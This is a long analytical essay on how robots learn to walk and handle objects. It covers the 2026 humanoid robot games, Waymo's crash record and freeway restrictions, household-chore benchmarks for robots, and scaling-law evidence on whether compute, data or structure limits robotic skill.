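A network that practises in only one version of the simulation often falls over in the real world, because it learns to exploit the simulator's errors, such as feet that never slip or motors that respond instantly. To prevent this, researchers vary the physics at random, a method called domain randomisation, which OpenAI used for its Rubik's cube hand. Some simulated copies of the robot have slippery feet, some carry a few extra kilograms, and some have weak motors or receive their sensor readings a few hundredths of a second late. The simulator also shoves them at random. Training raises the average score across all the copies, so a gait that works at only one level of friction scores badly. The method works as long as real conditions lie within the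 range covered in training.

The drawback is that a robot that has to be ready for ice at every step will take short, careful steps on dry concrete too. Engineers reduce this problem by giving the network a record of the robot's recent movements, from which it can infer what the robot is standing on. If a foot travels further than the motor command should have moved it, the foot is probably sliding. In 2020 an ETH group trained a robot this way, without cameras and only on simulated hard ground. The real robot then walked through mud, snow, thick vegetation and running water.

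Walking is easier to simulate than handling objects, partly because the simulator mainly has to model the robot's own body accurately, and engineers can weigh and measure that once. A slightly misplaced step also does little harm, because the next one can correct it.

To teach acrobatics, researchers also use recordings of people. They adapt a person's cartwheel or flip to the robot's proportions, then reward the simulated robot for staying close to the recording. A robot can do a backflip almost blind because the movements don't depend on what is lying on the floor. Crossing a cluttered bedroom looks easier, but the robot has to detect and avoid the objects in its way.

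### The 2026 robot games

Robots showed both the strengths and the limits of this training at the second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing from 22 to 26 August 2026. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* reports that 666 teams entered 2,056 robots. People's Daily's *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026) reports 51 events, nearly twice as many as the year before.

Tiangong Ultra, a humanoid built in Beijing, won the 100 metres in 8.64 seconds. Usain Bolt's record is 9.58 seconds, and Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026) notes that the best robot in 2025 took more than 12. Tiangong Ultra also ran 1,500 metres in 2 minutes 21.64 seconds, according to People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026). Its average speed was 10.6 metres per second, slightly faster than Bolt's over 100 metres. People tire and slow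 down over longer distances, but a robot can keep going until its battery runs low or its motors overheat. These are not official records, according to Live Science, because the robots competed in their own categories and conditions.

Better training accounts for only part of the improvement. Han Gang, a motion-control specialist at the centre that developed Tiangong Ultra, told People's Daily that hardware largely determines a robot's athletic performance. The team's robot joints produced 300 newton-metres of torque, or turning force, in 2025, and stronger joints have since become common across the industry. Han also credited lighter materials, better control programs and batteries that deliver power faster. The games are therefore poor evidence of how much computing power contributed, because a robot with weak legs would lose the sprint however much it had trained in simulation.

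There were also conspicuous failures. Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* describes robots that collapsed when the starting pistol fired, twitched while crossing obstacles, or could not brake after the finish and hit the safety wall. Tang Jian, chief technology officer of the same Beijing centre, rated current humanoids 60 out of 100 and said most of the missing points depend on stable control over long periods.

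The winner of the 400-metre obstacle race took 4 minutes 11.44 seconds, more than six times as long as Tiangong Ultra needed for 400 metres on the flat. The rules banned remote control in most races but allowed it in the obstacle races, so a human may have helped the winner. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*, report that Guo Yijie, who leads Tiangong Ultra's development, thinks the main difficulty is controlling the whole body in response to what the robot perceives. Guo called falls normal and said the team trains its robots to get up quickly.

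Robots did better when what they had to perceive was simple. At the opening ceremony, a humanoid called Xingzai rallied with the former tennis professional Zheng Jie and kept playing after a fall. Its developer, Galbot, had trained it through millions of rounds in virtual environments. A tennis ball is well suited to simulation because its flight follows well-known physics and the racket touches it for only a few thousandths of a second. The match was an exhibition, so it doesn't show how Xingzai would do against a player who was trying to win.

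Moravec compared robots' mobility with that of a one-year-old. Karen Adolph's laboratory at New York University found in 2012 that children between 12 and 19 months old fell about 17 times per hour of play. Legged robots have probably passed that standard on ordinary floors. An older child who scrambles over sofa cushions and scattered toys is harder to match, because every step depends on seeing what is there and judging whether it will hold.

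### Waymo's record on city streets

A driverless car has far fewer moving parts to control than a humanoid, and its basic task is to avoid touching anything. Most of the difficulty is in perceiving the road and predicting what other people will do. Google began developing driverless cars in 2009. The project became Waymo, which opened a public service without human drivers in Phoenix in 2020.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had travelled 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, regardless of who was at fault, which is 82% below the 3.77 it estimates for average human drivers in the same areas. The reduction was 95% for crashes that caused serious injury or death and 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% for front-to-rear collisions with injuries.

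Waymo calculated these figures itself and raised the human rate to account for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's reduction about 74%. The company also weighted the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, reached a similar result after examining about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them were 68% less frequent overall, but only 35% less frequent in San Francisco and 4% more frequent in Austin, where the sample was small. The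 institute relied on mileage that Waymo discloses voluntarily. It also compared the cars with all human drivers, including drunk and tired ones, so the cars' advantage over alert, sober drivers would be smaller.

Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, where its cars had problems in November 2026. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that three entered a construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco, and another appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways until it fixes the problem. The cars had also driven into construction zones in May, and the department acted partly because the problem came back after Waymo had taken steps to fix it.

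Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides across the country, which it had allowed in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo says nobody was hurt, and its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

These incidents show that a machine can misread an unusual scene even after a great deal of experience. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take more than 22,000 years to cover the distance that Waymo's cars have driven. Most learner drivers understand that they have to stay out the first time they meet a line of cones, because they know what road workers are and why the cones are there. People also drive into construction zones, though, so the incidents don't prove that Waymo is worse than people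 on freeways.

Waymo's cars are now safer than the average human driver on ordinary streets in the cities where they operate. Computing power is only part of the reason, because Waymo also made the job easier by choosing the cities, mapping their streets and fitting its cars with laser sensors. But it could not control pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, so its success is a bigger achievement in perception than robotic welding in a factory.

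### Holson's chores

The Robot Olympics, Physical Intelligence's attempt at Benjie Holson's chores in December 2025, is a better test of handling than most demonstrations, because somebody outside the company chose the tasks. Holson had divided them into five groups, each with a bronze, silver and gold level. With a model based on its π0.6, Physical Intelligence earned three golds and two silvers:

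| Group | Hardest chore completed | What stood in the way of more |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Gold: go through a self-closing door with a lever handle | |
| Laundry | Silver: turn a sock inside out | The gripper didn't fit inside a shirt sleeve |
| Tools | Gold: unlock a door with a key | |
| Fingertips | Silver: pick up mock dog mess with a plastic bag | The gripper could not peel an orange without a tool |
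| Wet work | Gold: wash a greasy pan with a sponge | |

The company collected less than nine hours of demonstrations for most chores, and about eight for the sock. Some conditions differed from Holson's. He had imagined a person handing over the key, but the robot picked it up from a table. For some chores the company used a robot fixed in place instead of a mobile one.

On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a chore. If a successful attempt counts as 100%, the failed ones got about 42% of the way, so the robots typically failed in the middle of a chore. Physical Intelligence said it had not tried everything it could to raise the success rate.

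The ordinary vision-language model, which had no earlier training on robots, completed none of the chores and got 9% of the way on average. Robot pre-training therefore made a very large difference, but it gave π0.6 more data, a different kind of data and more training compute, and the experiment did not vary the three separately. The kind of data probably mattered most, because the ordinary model had already been trained with a great deal of compute.

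In a follow-up post in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Benjie Holson sets harder chores, including catching a thrown egg, putting a cover on a duvet, separating an egg yolk using the shell, and sorting a poker hand while hiding it from an opponent. Several of the original chores also remain unclaimed, including pushing open a self-closing door and a version of the key task that requires turning the key around and inserting it with one hand. Robots may take up to ten times as long as a person, which gives them 46 minutes for the duvet.

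### Unfamiliar homes and robots

A household robot has to work in homes it has never seen, and few companies publish results for that. The clearest figure, from April 2025, is that Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model succeeded 50% to 80% of the time on tasks such as cleaning an unfamiliar kitchen, according to TBPN's summary of an interview, *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025). Earlier methods almost never succeeded, because they needed training data from the same place.

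Physical Intelligence tested which data helped by training further versions of π0.5, each with one source left out, which makes this a cleaner comparison than the one in the Robot Olympics. In settings like those it had trained on, the full model followed instructions correctly 86% of the time. The figure fell to 74% without recordings from other kinds of robot, and to 66% without recordings of fixed robots in many other homes. Leaving out captioned pictures and other web data made no difference to this measure, though web data may matter more when the robot meets objects missing from its own recordings.

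Physical Intelligence released a newer general model, π0.7, in April 2026. The company's paper *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model performs as well as models fine-tuned for a single job and can do some tasks that were absent from its training data. In one test, it folded T-shirts using a pair of industrial arms for which the company had no recordings of folding. It succeeded 80% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Experienced human operators had the same success rate on their first attempts at controlling that robot remotely. The comparison is fair to the model because both used the same arms, but people folding with their own hands would hardly ever fail.

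Google DeepMind had reported a similar transfer between robot bodies in September 2025. Its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model could make a humanoid do tasks whose training examples came only from a two-armed table-top robot. Such transfer could ease the shortage of data, because recordings from one kind of robot can help train others.

Some of the remaining failures have little to do with movement. In an early experiment with an air fryer, π0.7 succeeded 5% of the time. After a researcher spent about half an hour improving the wording of the instructions, it succeeded 95% of the time, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can*. The model could already make the necessary movements but usually failed to interpret the original instructions correctly. A person who had never seen an air fryer would probably have needed less help.

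### Doing one job thousands of times

Robots do much better when they repeat one job. In April 2026 the American company Generalist released GEN-1, a model that learned from more than half a million hours of recordings. The recordings came from devices that people wore while they did everyday activities, and none came from robots. The company then gave the model about one hour of robot data per task. Generalist's *GEN-1* compares it with the company's model from five months earlier, GEN-0, and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pre-training:

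| Task | GEN-0 without pre-training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The company's advertised averages of 19%, 64% and 99% match the averages for these three tasks, so they don't measure household work in general. Generalist says that some of the other tasks it tried did not reach 99%. The improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1 came from more data and compute, better training methods, learning by trial and reward, and changes to how the model runs. Like the Robot Olympics, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

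The half a million hours of data amount to about 57 years. That is far more than the one year Goldberg counted in the largest robot dataset in 2025, but only half a percent of the 100 million hours Yao thinks robots need. GEN-1's results count against Levine's view that recordings of people can only supplement data from real robots, because on these tasks one hour of robot data was enough to supplement the recordings.

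Generalist's long runs are better evidence of reliability than its percentages. Its robots folded 86 T-shirts in a row, folded 200 boxes, and packed 1,800 blocks without help. A robot that failed on one T-shirt in 30 would have only about a 5% chance of folding 86 without a mistake, so the true failure rate is probably lower. For the blocks, the same reasoning gives a rate below one in 600. Both estimates hold only if the company didn't pick its best run out of many.

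GEN-1 is also faster than earlier models. It folds a box in about 12 seconds, while GEN-0 and Physical Intelligence's π0 took about 34 seconds on the same kind of box. It can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task. When something goes wrong, it often recovers in ways nobody programmed. For example, if a washer slips in its grip, the robot might put it down and pick it up again, push it partway into its slot to get a better hold, or use its other hand.

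Customers' sites are a harder test than a company's own laboratory. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes a robot running π0.6 that worked without help 92% of the time at a commercial laundry, so a person had to take over for about five minutes in every hour. In a warehouse, the same model packed 165 items per hour. A customer quoted by Physical Intelligence reported less fatigue among its remote intervention team, so people were still watching and stepping in.

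At the Beijing games, robots competed at practical jobs as well as in races. In a contest to assemble parts with power tools, the winning robot drove 18 screws in five minutes without human help, according to People's Daily. It took about 17 seconds per screw, while a person with an electric screwdriver needs only a few. Other events included weighing powder and picking up beans with tweezers. An engineer from the robot maker Unitree told Yicai Global that the typical problems were interrupted movements, misidentified targets and failed grasps.

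A success rate of 99% would be good enough for some factory work, where a person can deal with the occasional bad box, but it is less impressive in a home. A robot with a 99% chance of putting away each dish correctly would make at least one mistake in about a third of 40-dish loads. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the mistake is a misplaced spoon or a broken glass. Physical Intelligence wanted to reach 98% or 99% before it sold to households, and in the 2025 interview it called fifteen years a realistic timeline. Progress since then has been fast enough that that estimate may prove too cautious, but the 99% results come from repeated jobs, not from work in unfamiliar kitchens.

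### Robots and young children

No robot yet matches a young child at a broad set of chores. The roboticist Holson puts the current level at "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer", which is an impression, not a measurement. BabyVision gave models and children the same picture puzzles, but no widely used test gives robots and children the same chores.

The robots would beat three-year-olds at some chores. Few three-year-olds can unlock a door with a key, and hardly any could fold 86 T-shirts in a row. Children also struggle with fine movements. Holson put opening a granola bar on the new list after his wife, a preschool teacher, said that children need help with snack packaging.

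Young children can do a much wider range of physical tasks than any one robot. A four-year-old visiting a new house can take off their own shoes, find the toy box, climb onto a chair, ask for a drink and carry the cup to the sink, without practicing there first. Most robots that fold laundry well could not climb onto the chair, and the robots that win races in Beijing are different from those that make sandwiches. Even in simulation, where the hardware can't break, robots completed only 12% of the household activities in BEHAVIOR-1K.

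General models such as π0.7 are narrowing the gap, because one set of weights can now fold laundry, make espresso and build boxes. They still need more practice than a child does. One robot, which had already trained on a large collection of robot recordings, succeeded about half the time after nine hours of demonstrations. A child who has learned to turn one sock the right way out can usually do the next one, even if it is a different size.

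## Which measurements would tell compute from structure

Robots are getting better at handling objects, which is consistent with every explanation of Moravec's paradox. The explanations differ in how fast they predict a robot's errors should fall when developers add compute and change nothing else. In the past few years, researchers have begun to measure that rate for robots with scaling curves.

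### A higher curve or a flatter one

When researchers plot a model's error against its training compute, the points often lie close to a power law:

error = *a* × *C*^(−α)

*C* is compute, *a* sets how large the error is at a given amount of compute, and α sets how steeply the error falls as compute grows. Each doubling of compute removes about 19% of the error when α = 0.3 and about 2% when α = 0.03.

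If the compute explanation is right, embodied tasks should have a larger *a* than formal tasks but a similar α. Robots would start with more errors, but each doubling of compute would remove about the same share of them. If a structural explanation is right, embodied tasks should have a much smaller α, or their error should level off at a floor that no amount of compute removes, which researchers add to the formula as a constant, *E*.

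The following numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much depends on α:

- To halve the error, developers need 2^(1/α) times the compute. That is about 10 times for α = 0.3 and about 10 billion times for α = 0.03.
- Suppose *a* is ten times larger for folding laundry than for algebra, and α is 0.3 for both. To bring the laundry error down to the algebra error, developers need 10^(1/0.3), or about 2,150, times the compute. That is 11 doublings.
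- If α were 0.03 for laundry, removing nine-tenths of the error would take more than 10^33 times the compute.

Eleven doublings take 17 to 22 years if computers double in speed for a given price every 18 months to two years. Developers have increased training compute much faster by buying more chips. A trend line from Epoch AI implies that the training compute of leading models for handling objects doubled about every five and a half months from 2018 to 2025. At that pace, 11 doublings take about five years.

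The evolutionary explanation is harder to test this way. Erdil attributes much of the human advantage to better algorithms. Suppose the brain's method for grasping is 1,000 times more efficient than any engineered method. A machine would then match people once it had 1,000 times their compute, and its curve would have a larger *a* and the same α, as the compute explanation predicts. A steep curve therefore would not rule out better algorithms in the brain, although a flat one would count against the compute explanation.

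Data also complicates the test. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recounts a 2022 finding that a language model's size and its training data should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. Curves for language models therefore usually show the effect of adding compute and fresh text together. A robotics laboratory that enlarges its model but reuses the same recordings will probably see its curve flatten sooner. The survey adds that recordings of robot movements are so similar that much of a large dataset is effectively repeated data.

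### Curves measured on robots

Sartor and Thompson's *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) has the broadest collection of robot scaling curves. They searched 327 papers for experiments that varied the data, the model size or the compute, found them in only 13%, and fitted a power law to the failure rate in each experiment. For comparison, they quote the exponent that Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured for language models in 2020.

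| What grew | Error measured | Average α | Increase needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, language models | Surprise at the next word | 0.05 | 1 million times |
| Compute, robots | Failure rate | 0.141 | 140 times |
| Model size, robots | Failure rate | 0.246 | 17 times |
| Demonstrations, robots | Failure rate | 0.276 | 12 times |

The table's two kinds of error are not comparable, so the much larger improvement for robots does not show that compute helps them more than it helps language models. A language model's error measures how improbable the model rated the actual next word. Ten times as much compute lowers that error by only about 11%, but small reductions have gone with large gains in ability. A robot's failure rate measures how often it fails at chores. A fair comparison would need one measure for both kinds of task, such as the share of tasks failed.

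The robot figure for compute is also uncertain. All 24 compute experiments came from a single paper, which trained models for more or fewer rounds on the same data. The largest run used about 10^19 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the number used to train GPT-3 in 2020. By contrast, some of the language trends hold over a more than ten-millionfold increase in compute, data or model size. Sartor and Thompson also left out the 13% of experiments whose exponents fell outside 0 to 1. This would exclude any experiment in which extra resources made the robot worse.

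The results for familiar and unfamiliar tasks may matter more for household robots. The exponent for demonstrations was 0.389 on tasks the robot had seen in training and 0.155 on tasks it had not. The best success rate in a typical experiment was 70%. Cutting the failure rate from 30% to 1% would take about 6,000 times as many demonstrations for familiar tasks, but more than 3 billion times as many for unfamiliar ones. Nobody will collect that many, so if the exponent for unfamiliar tasks is right, robots will need a different kind of data or a better method to work in unfamiliar places.

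Varied training data may be more useful than repetitive data. Sartor and Thompson cite a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, which varied the number of different objects and environments in the data and found exponents between 0.446 and 0.844. At those rates, two to five times as many environments would halve the error. Repeating demonstrations in the same place helped less.

### The flattening curve

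*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026) measured the effect of compute more directly. It tested world models, programs that predict how a scene will change when a robot makes a given movement. The models had between 22 million and 8 billion weights, and their training compute ranged from 2 × 10^19 to 9.5 × 10^22 operations. All of them were trained on the same mixture of 23 datasets, totaling 6,692 hours of robot activity. The paper measured how far each model's predictions were from what happened in scenes outside its training data.

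On recordings from a real robot, the simple power law had an α of 0.151 and a floor of 0.182. It predicts that a hundredfold increase in compute beyond the largest run would lower the error from about 0.22 to 0.20. A more flexible formula, in which the exponent itself changes with compute, better predicted the errors of the two largest models, which the researchers had left out of the fit. Under that formula, the error could never fall below 0.218. Zholus and colleagues conclude that their models are close to saturation with their current data and training.

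Structural explanations predict a curve that flattens like this, but a floor can have several causes. Some events, such as exactly how a dropped sock will land, are unpredictable for any model. Part of the floor also came from the training method. The models were first trained to predict only two steps ahead. Training them to predict ten steps ahead, partly on sharper images, took more compute per step, but above about 10^21 operations it gave a lower error for the same total compute. The estimated floor also fell.

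Zholus and colleagues also had the models plan movements in simulated kitchens. Skills appeared in a fairly regular order as training compute grew:

- moving the robot's hand to a chosen position, at about 10^20 operations
- doing so while holding an object, at about 3 × 10^20
- reaching around an obstacle, at about 10^21
- pushing an object towards a target, at about 10^22

This looks like Moravec's flood reaching higher and higher ground, and is some of the best evidence in robotics for the compute explanation. But the obstacle result depended on the training method. With the original two-step training, extra compute helped only erratically, and a model with 300 million weights did better than one with a billion. The gains were also modest on a real robot arm. Doubling the model from 4 to 8 billion weights raised its success rate from 60% to 67% at grasping, from 30% to 50% at lifting,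 and from 21% to 27% at picking up an object and placing it elsewhere.

### Curves that keep falling

Other robot curves have not flattened. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) describes models trained on 270,000 hours of people and devices handling objects, about forty times as much activity as RoboJEPA had. Models with 1 billion weights soon stopped getting better at predicting the next movement in a task they had not seen, but models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving as training continued. More pre-training data also lowered the error after fine-tuning, roughly as a power law, on all 16 sets of tasks the company tried.

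Language researchers had also seen small models stop improving with more data, but at around 10 million weights. Generalist AI connects the hundredfold difference to Moravec's paradox and suggests that physical skill has a higher compute threshold. In the formula, this is closer to a larger *a* than to a smaller α. But the comparison is loose, because the size at which a model stops improving depends on the amount and variety of its data. The company's graph also gives compute only relative to its largest run, so outsiders can't tell how much compute the threshold is.

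*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (January 2026) reported that a vision-language-action model was still improving at 20,000 hours of real robot data from nine kinds of robot. *Physical AI* lists a 2025 study that trained models on 500,000 hours of driving and found that error fell as a power law in compute. The models also improved in tests where their own choices affected what happened next, which is harder than predicting what a recorded driver did.

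Driving is an embodied task, so a steady power law there counts against the idea that seeing and moving inherently resist compute. It is also the embodied task with the most recorded data, since every car journey can produce hours of video and steering commands. The error curves that keep falling come from developers with a lot of data, while RoboJEPA's flattened on a much smaller collection. This pattern fits the data explanation best, although the studies measured different errors.

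### Whether robotics has had the compute test

Language models improved while developers enormously increased training compute. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 26 models that handle objects and found that, as of August 2025, the largest typically used about 1% as much as the leading models in other fields. Even this overstates the compute used to learn physical skills, because when a robot model starts from a vision-language model, Epoch AI includes all of the vision-language model's training compute.

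The most compute Epoch AI could find for training specifically on robot tasks was about 10^23 operations, for Nvidia's GR00T N1.5. GPT-3 used about three times as much as GR00T N1.5 in 2020, and xAI's Grok 4 used about 5,000 times as much as GR00T N1.5 in 2025. By this measure, robotics had not yet reached the scale at which language models wrote fluent paragraphs but drifted off topic.

The estimates leave out the compute used to run simulations and generate training examples. That can be substantial, since the largest of Nvidia's Cosmos video models, which supplied data for an earlier GR00T, took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI also omitted many models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, because their developers had not disclosed enough. Robot models have grown since, but RoboJEPA's largest run in October 2026 was still just under 10^23 operations.

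A supporter of the compute explanation can therefore say that robotics has not had the test that language had. But Google and Nvidia, which built many of these robot models, could have used far more chips if they had expected it to work. Epoch AI thinks the gap probably reflects "limits on how effectively compute can be used" with the available data and hardware. It says robots could improve quickly if those limits ease, because the chips already exist. If Epoch AI is right, data limits have prevented the compute test.

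### Five experiments

Several experiments could separate the explanations better than the existing curves do.

| Experiment | If compute is the main difference | If structure is the main difference | Done so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the model but keep the robot data fixed | Failures keep falling | Failures soon stop falling | Yes, on a small scale |
| Compare skills that simulate well with skills that don't | Robots learn first whatever needs least compute | Robots learn first whatever simulates well | Only by comparing quite different skills |
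| Give the robot longer to think | All parts of a task improve | Planning improves but fine movement doesn't | Partly |
| Spend as much on robots as on language models | Robots catch up after a delay | Robots stay behind | No |
| Score successive general models on formal and embodied tasks | Both error rates fall at similar rates | The embodied error rate falls more slowly | For single models, not a series |

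#### Larger models, same robot data

In November 2026 Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, came close to the first experiment. They connected vision-language models with between 2 and 552 billion weights to a smaller network that turns what the model sees into movements. They trained only the smaller network, using the same demonstrations and the same number of training steps each time. On one set of simulated tabletop tasks, they varied the number of demonstrations as well, and got these success rates:

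| Demonstrations per task | 2 billion weights | 8 billion | 32 billion | 552 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.4% | 60.6% | 61.2% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 70.0% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| 25 | 85.2% | 83.0% | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 50 | 85.6% | 88.6% | 95.2% | 95.4% |

With five demonstrations, the smallest model failed 60.6% of the time, and a model 276 times larger failed 22.6% of the time. Giving the smallest model ten times as many demonstrations cut its failure rate to 14.4%. Size helped even though the robot data stayed the same, which we would not expect if data alone explained performance. But the tenfold increase in demonstrations helped more than the 276-fold increase in size.

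Increasing model size helped less on harder tests. When Yu and colleagues changed the objects and surroundings, the failure rate fell from 76.7% for one of the 2-billion-weight models to 54.9% for the largest. On tasks for two robot hands with everything randomised, it fell only from 79.3% to 75.6%. A power law fitted through those last two points has an exponent below 0.01, and at that rate no feasible increase in size would halve the failure rate. Two points can't establish a curve, but the result matches what a structural explanation predicts for dexterity.

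The experiment did not isolate size perfectly, because the 552-billion-weight model came from a different developer than the smaller ones and received more than twice as many tokens for each observation. Results were mixed among models from the same family. Alibaba's Qwen model with 32 billion weights did worse than the version with 2 billion on the tests with changed surroundings.

They also had a real two-armed robot plug in a phone charger. It succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts with the 2-billion-weight model and 9 of 10 with the largest. A version that used the vision-language part of Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which is small but had trained on a lot of robot data, succeeded in 8 of 10. When the charger or the socket was moved, the 2-billion-weight version succeeded in 5 of 15 attempts, the largest in 8 and the π0.5 version in 7. Robot data therefore made up for most of the difference in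 size, although with so few attempts the differences could partly be luck.

These results weaken the argument in the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) that new frontier models seldom lead directly to better robots because small vision-language models are usually good enough for what robots need from them, such as identifying objects. In the charger test, the larger model helped mainly with aligning and inserting the plug.

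#### Skills that simulate well

If data is the obstacle, computers can remove it only for skills they can simulate faithfully, whereas if compute is all that matters, ease of simulation should make no difference. Walking fits the data explanation. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained one program on about 1,000 simulated robot bodies with two, four or six legs, and it then controlled real robots without further training. Building 1,000 real robots to collect the same experience would have been impractical.

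But walking may also need less compute than washing dishes, and then both views predict the same order. A better experiment would compare two versions of one skill. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) describes a robot that inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, taking about 27 seconds each. Connectors on flexible cables are much harder because the cable twists and sags. Researchers could have the same model insert the same plug with and without a loose cable, and see whether extra compute closes the gap.

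Robots can still perform some skills that are hard to simulate. Rivière and Denain report that the Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug flexible cable connectors into battery packs, with a claimed reliability of 99%. A factory can collect real data on one type of connector all day, but a household robot can't do that for every cable in a house.

#### More time to think

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can control robots directly by writing out numerical movements, so researchers can test what a general model gains from a larger budget at run time. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that well-designed supporting software, examples in the prompt and enough time to act brought scores on many isolated tests close to the maximum. The remaining problems it lists include applying skills to new tasks, recovering from failure, and limits on time and cost. These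 results favour the compute explanation more than most evidence about robots does.

Tests of fine movement were less encouraging. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, September 2026) found that the model was good at choosing targets and preparing a grasp but struggled to coordinate the fingers of a robot hand. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) cites another evaluation that found the same gap between understanding a task and controlling movement precisely. Thinking for longer does not give a model the touch sensing it lacks.

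Robots can also use extra computing to check planned movements before making them. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) argues that this can help more than further training of the program that proposes the movements. But checking adds delay, which limits how much of it is practical. Even without any written reasoning, the largest ScaleVLA model took a median of 384 milliseconds to send the charger robot its next set of movements, nearly as long as a glass takes to fall from a table.

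#### Matched spending

Comparing a robot model with a leading language model trained on the same number of FLOP would be unfair, because training compute leaves out the main costs of robot data. *Physical AI* mentions robot time, human operators and the work of resetting the scene after each attempt. A better experiment would give a robotics laboratory the whole budget of a leading language model and let it divide the money between chips, robots and people. If the laboratory got the best results by spending most of the money on recordings, that would be evidence that data is the scarcer resource. If spending on chips improved its robots just as fast as spending on recordings, that would support the compute explanation.

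#### One model, two kinds of task

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems, according to OpenAI. In Galbot's tests, it succeeded in 48% of attempts at robot handling tasks, even with π0.5 carrying out some of the movements, and in 38.7% at simulated household tasks. It followed spoken-style directions through buildings 92% of the time. Navigation requires sensing and moving but hardly any contact with objects, so the gap may have more to do with contact than with embodiment in general.

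A single model's scores can't show how quickly its performance on each task improves with compute. Both explanations predict that a general model in 2026 will be better at mathematics than at handling objects. To tell them apart, researchers would have to run the same robot tests on several generations of a model and record how much compute each one used. Measuring this improvement may become difficult for mathematics, since a test on which a model already scores 98% leaves little error to measure.

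Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Where is Physical RSI capability from?*, compared models on 18 handling tasks, giving each the same amount of practice. Models with similar average scores on public tests sometimes differed widely in how well they did the tasks and how fast they improved. This suggests that general ability, which grows with compute, does not by itself determine how well a model can use a robot. Li and colleagues propose that different abilities limit different parts of the learning process. One of these could be precise vision, which compute might still improve.

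### Why a shrinking gap is not enough

Even if robots catch up with other software by 2030, the dispute could remain unsettled, because compute, data and money have all grown while methods have improved. For example, in the five months between GEN-0 and GEN-1, Generalist cut its average failure rate on three repeated jobs from 36% to 1%, and its collection of recordings grew from 270,000 hours to half a million. By Sartor and Thompson's average exponent for data, the extra recordings alone would have cut the failure rate only to about 30%.

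Unless the exponent is badly wrong for these tasks, most of the improvement came from the extra compute and new methods that Generalist AI introduced at the same time. Its next model, GEN-1.5, can learn a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration, according to the company's home page. Any of the rival explanations could account for part of this progress.

A gap that stays open would be just as ambiguous. If robots are still clumsy in 2030, a supporter of the compute explanation can blame too little compute, and a critic can blame a lack of data or of durable hands. To separate the effects of compute and data, researchers would have to train models at every combination of several levels of compute and several levels of robot data, as Yu and colleagues did on a small scale for model size and demonstrations. Having a person steer the same robots by remote control would help separate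 the limits of the body from those of the model.

These experiments need far more attempts than researchers usually make. The ScaleVLA comparison used ten, but reliably distinguishing a 98% success rate from a 99% one takes about 2,300 attempts with each model. If a robot needs two minutes per attempt to plug in a charger, that is about 77 hours for each model, plus the time to reset the scene. A laboratory with ten robots could do it in a day.
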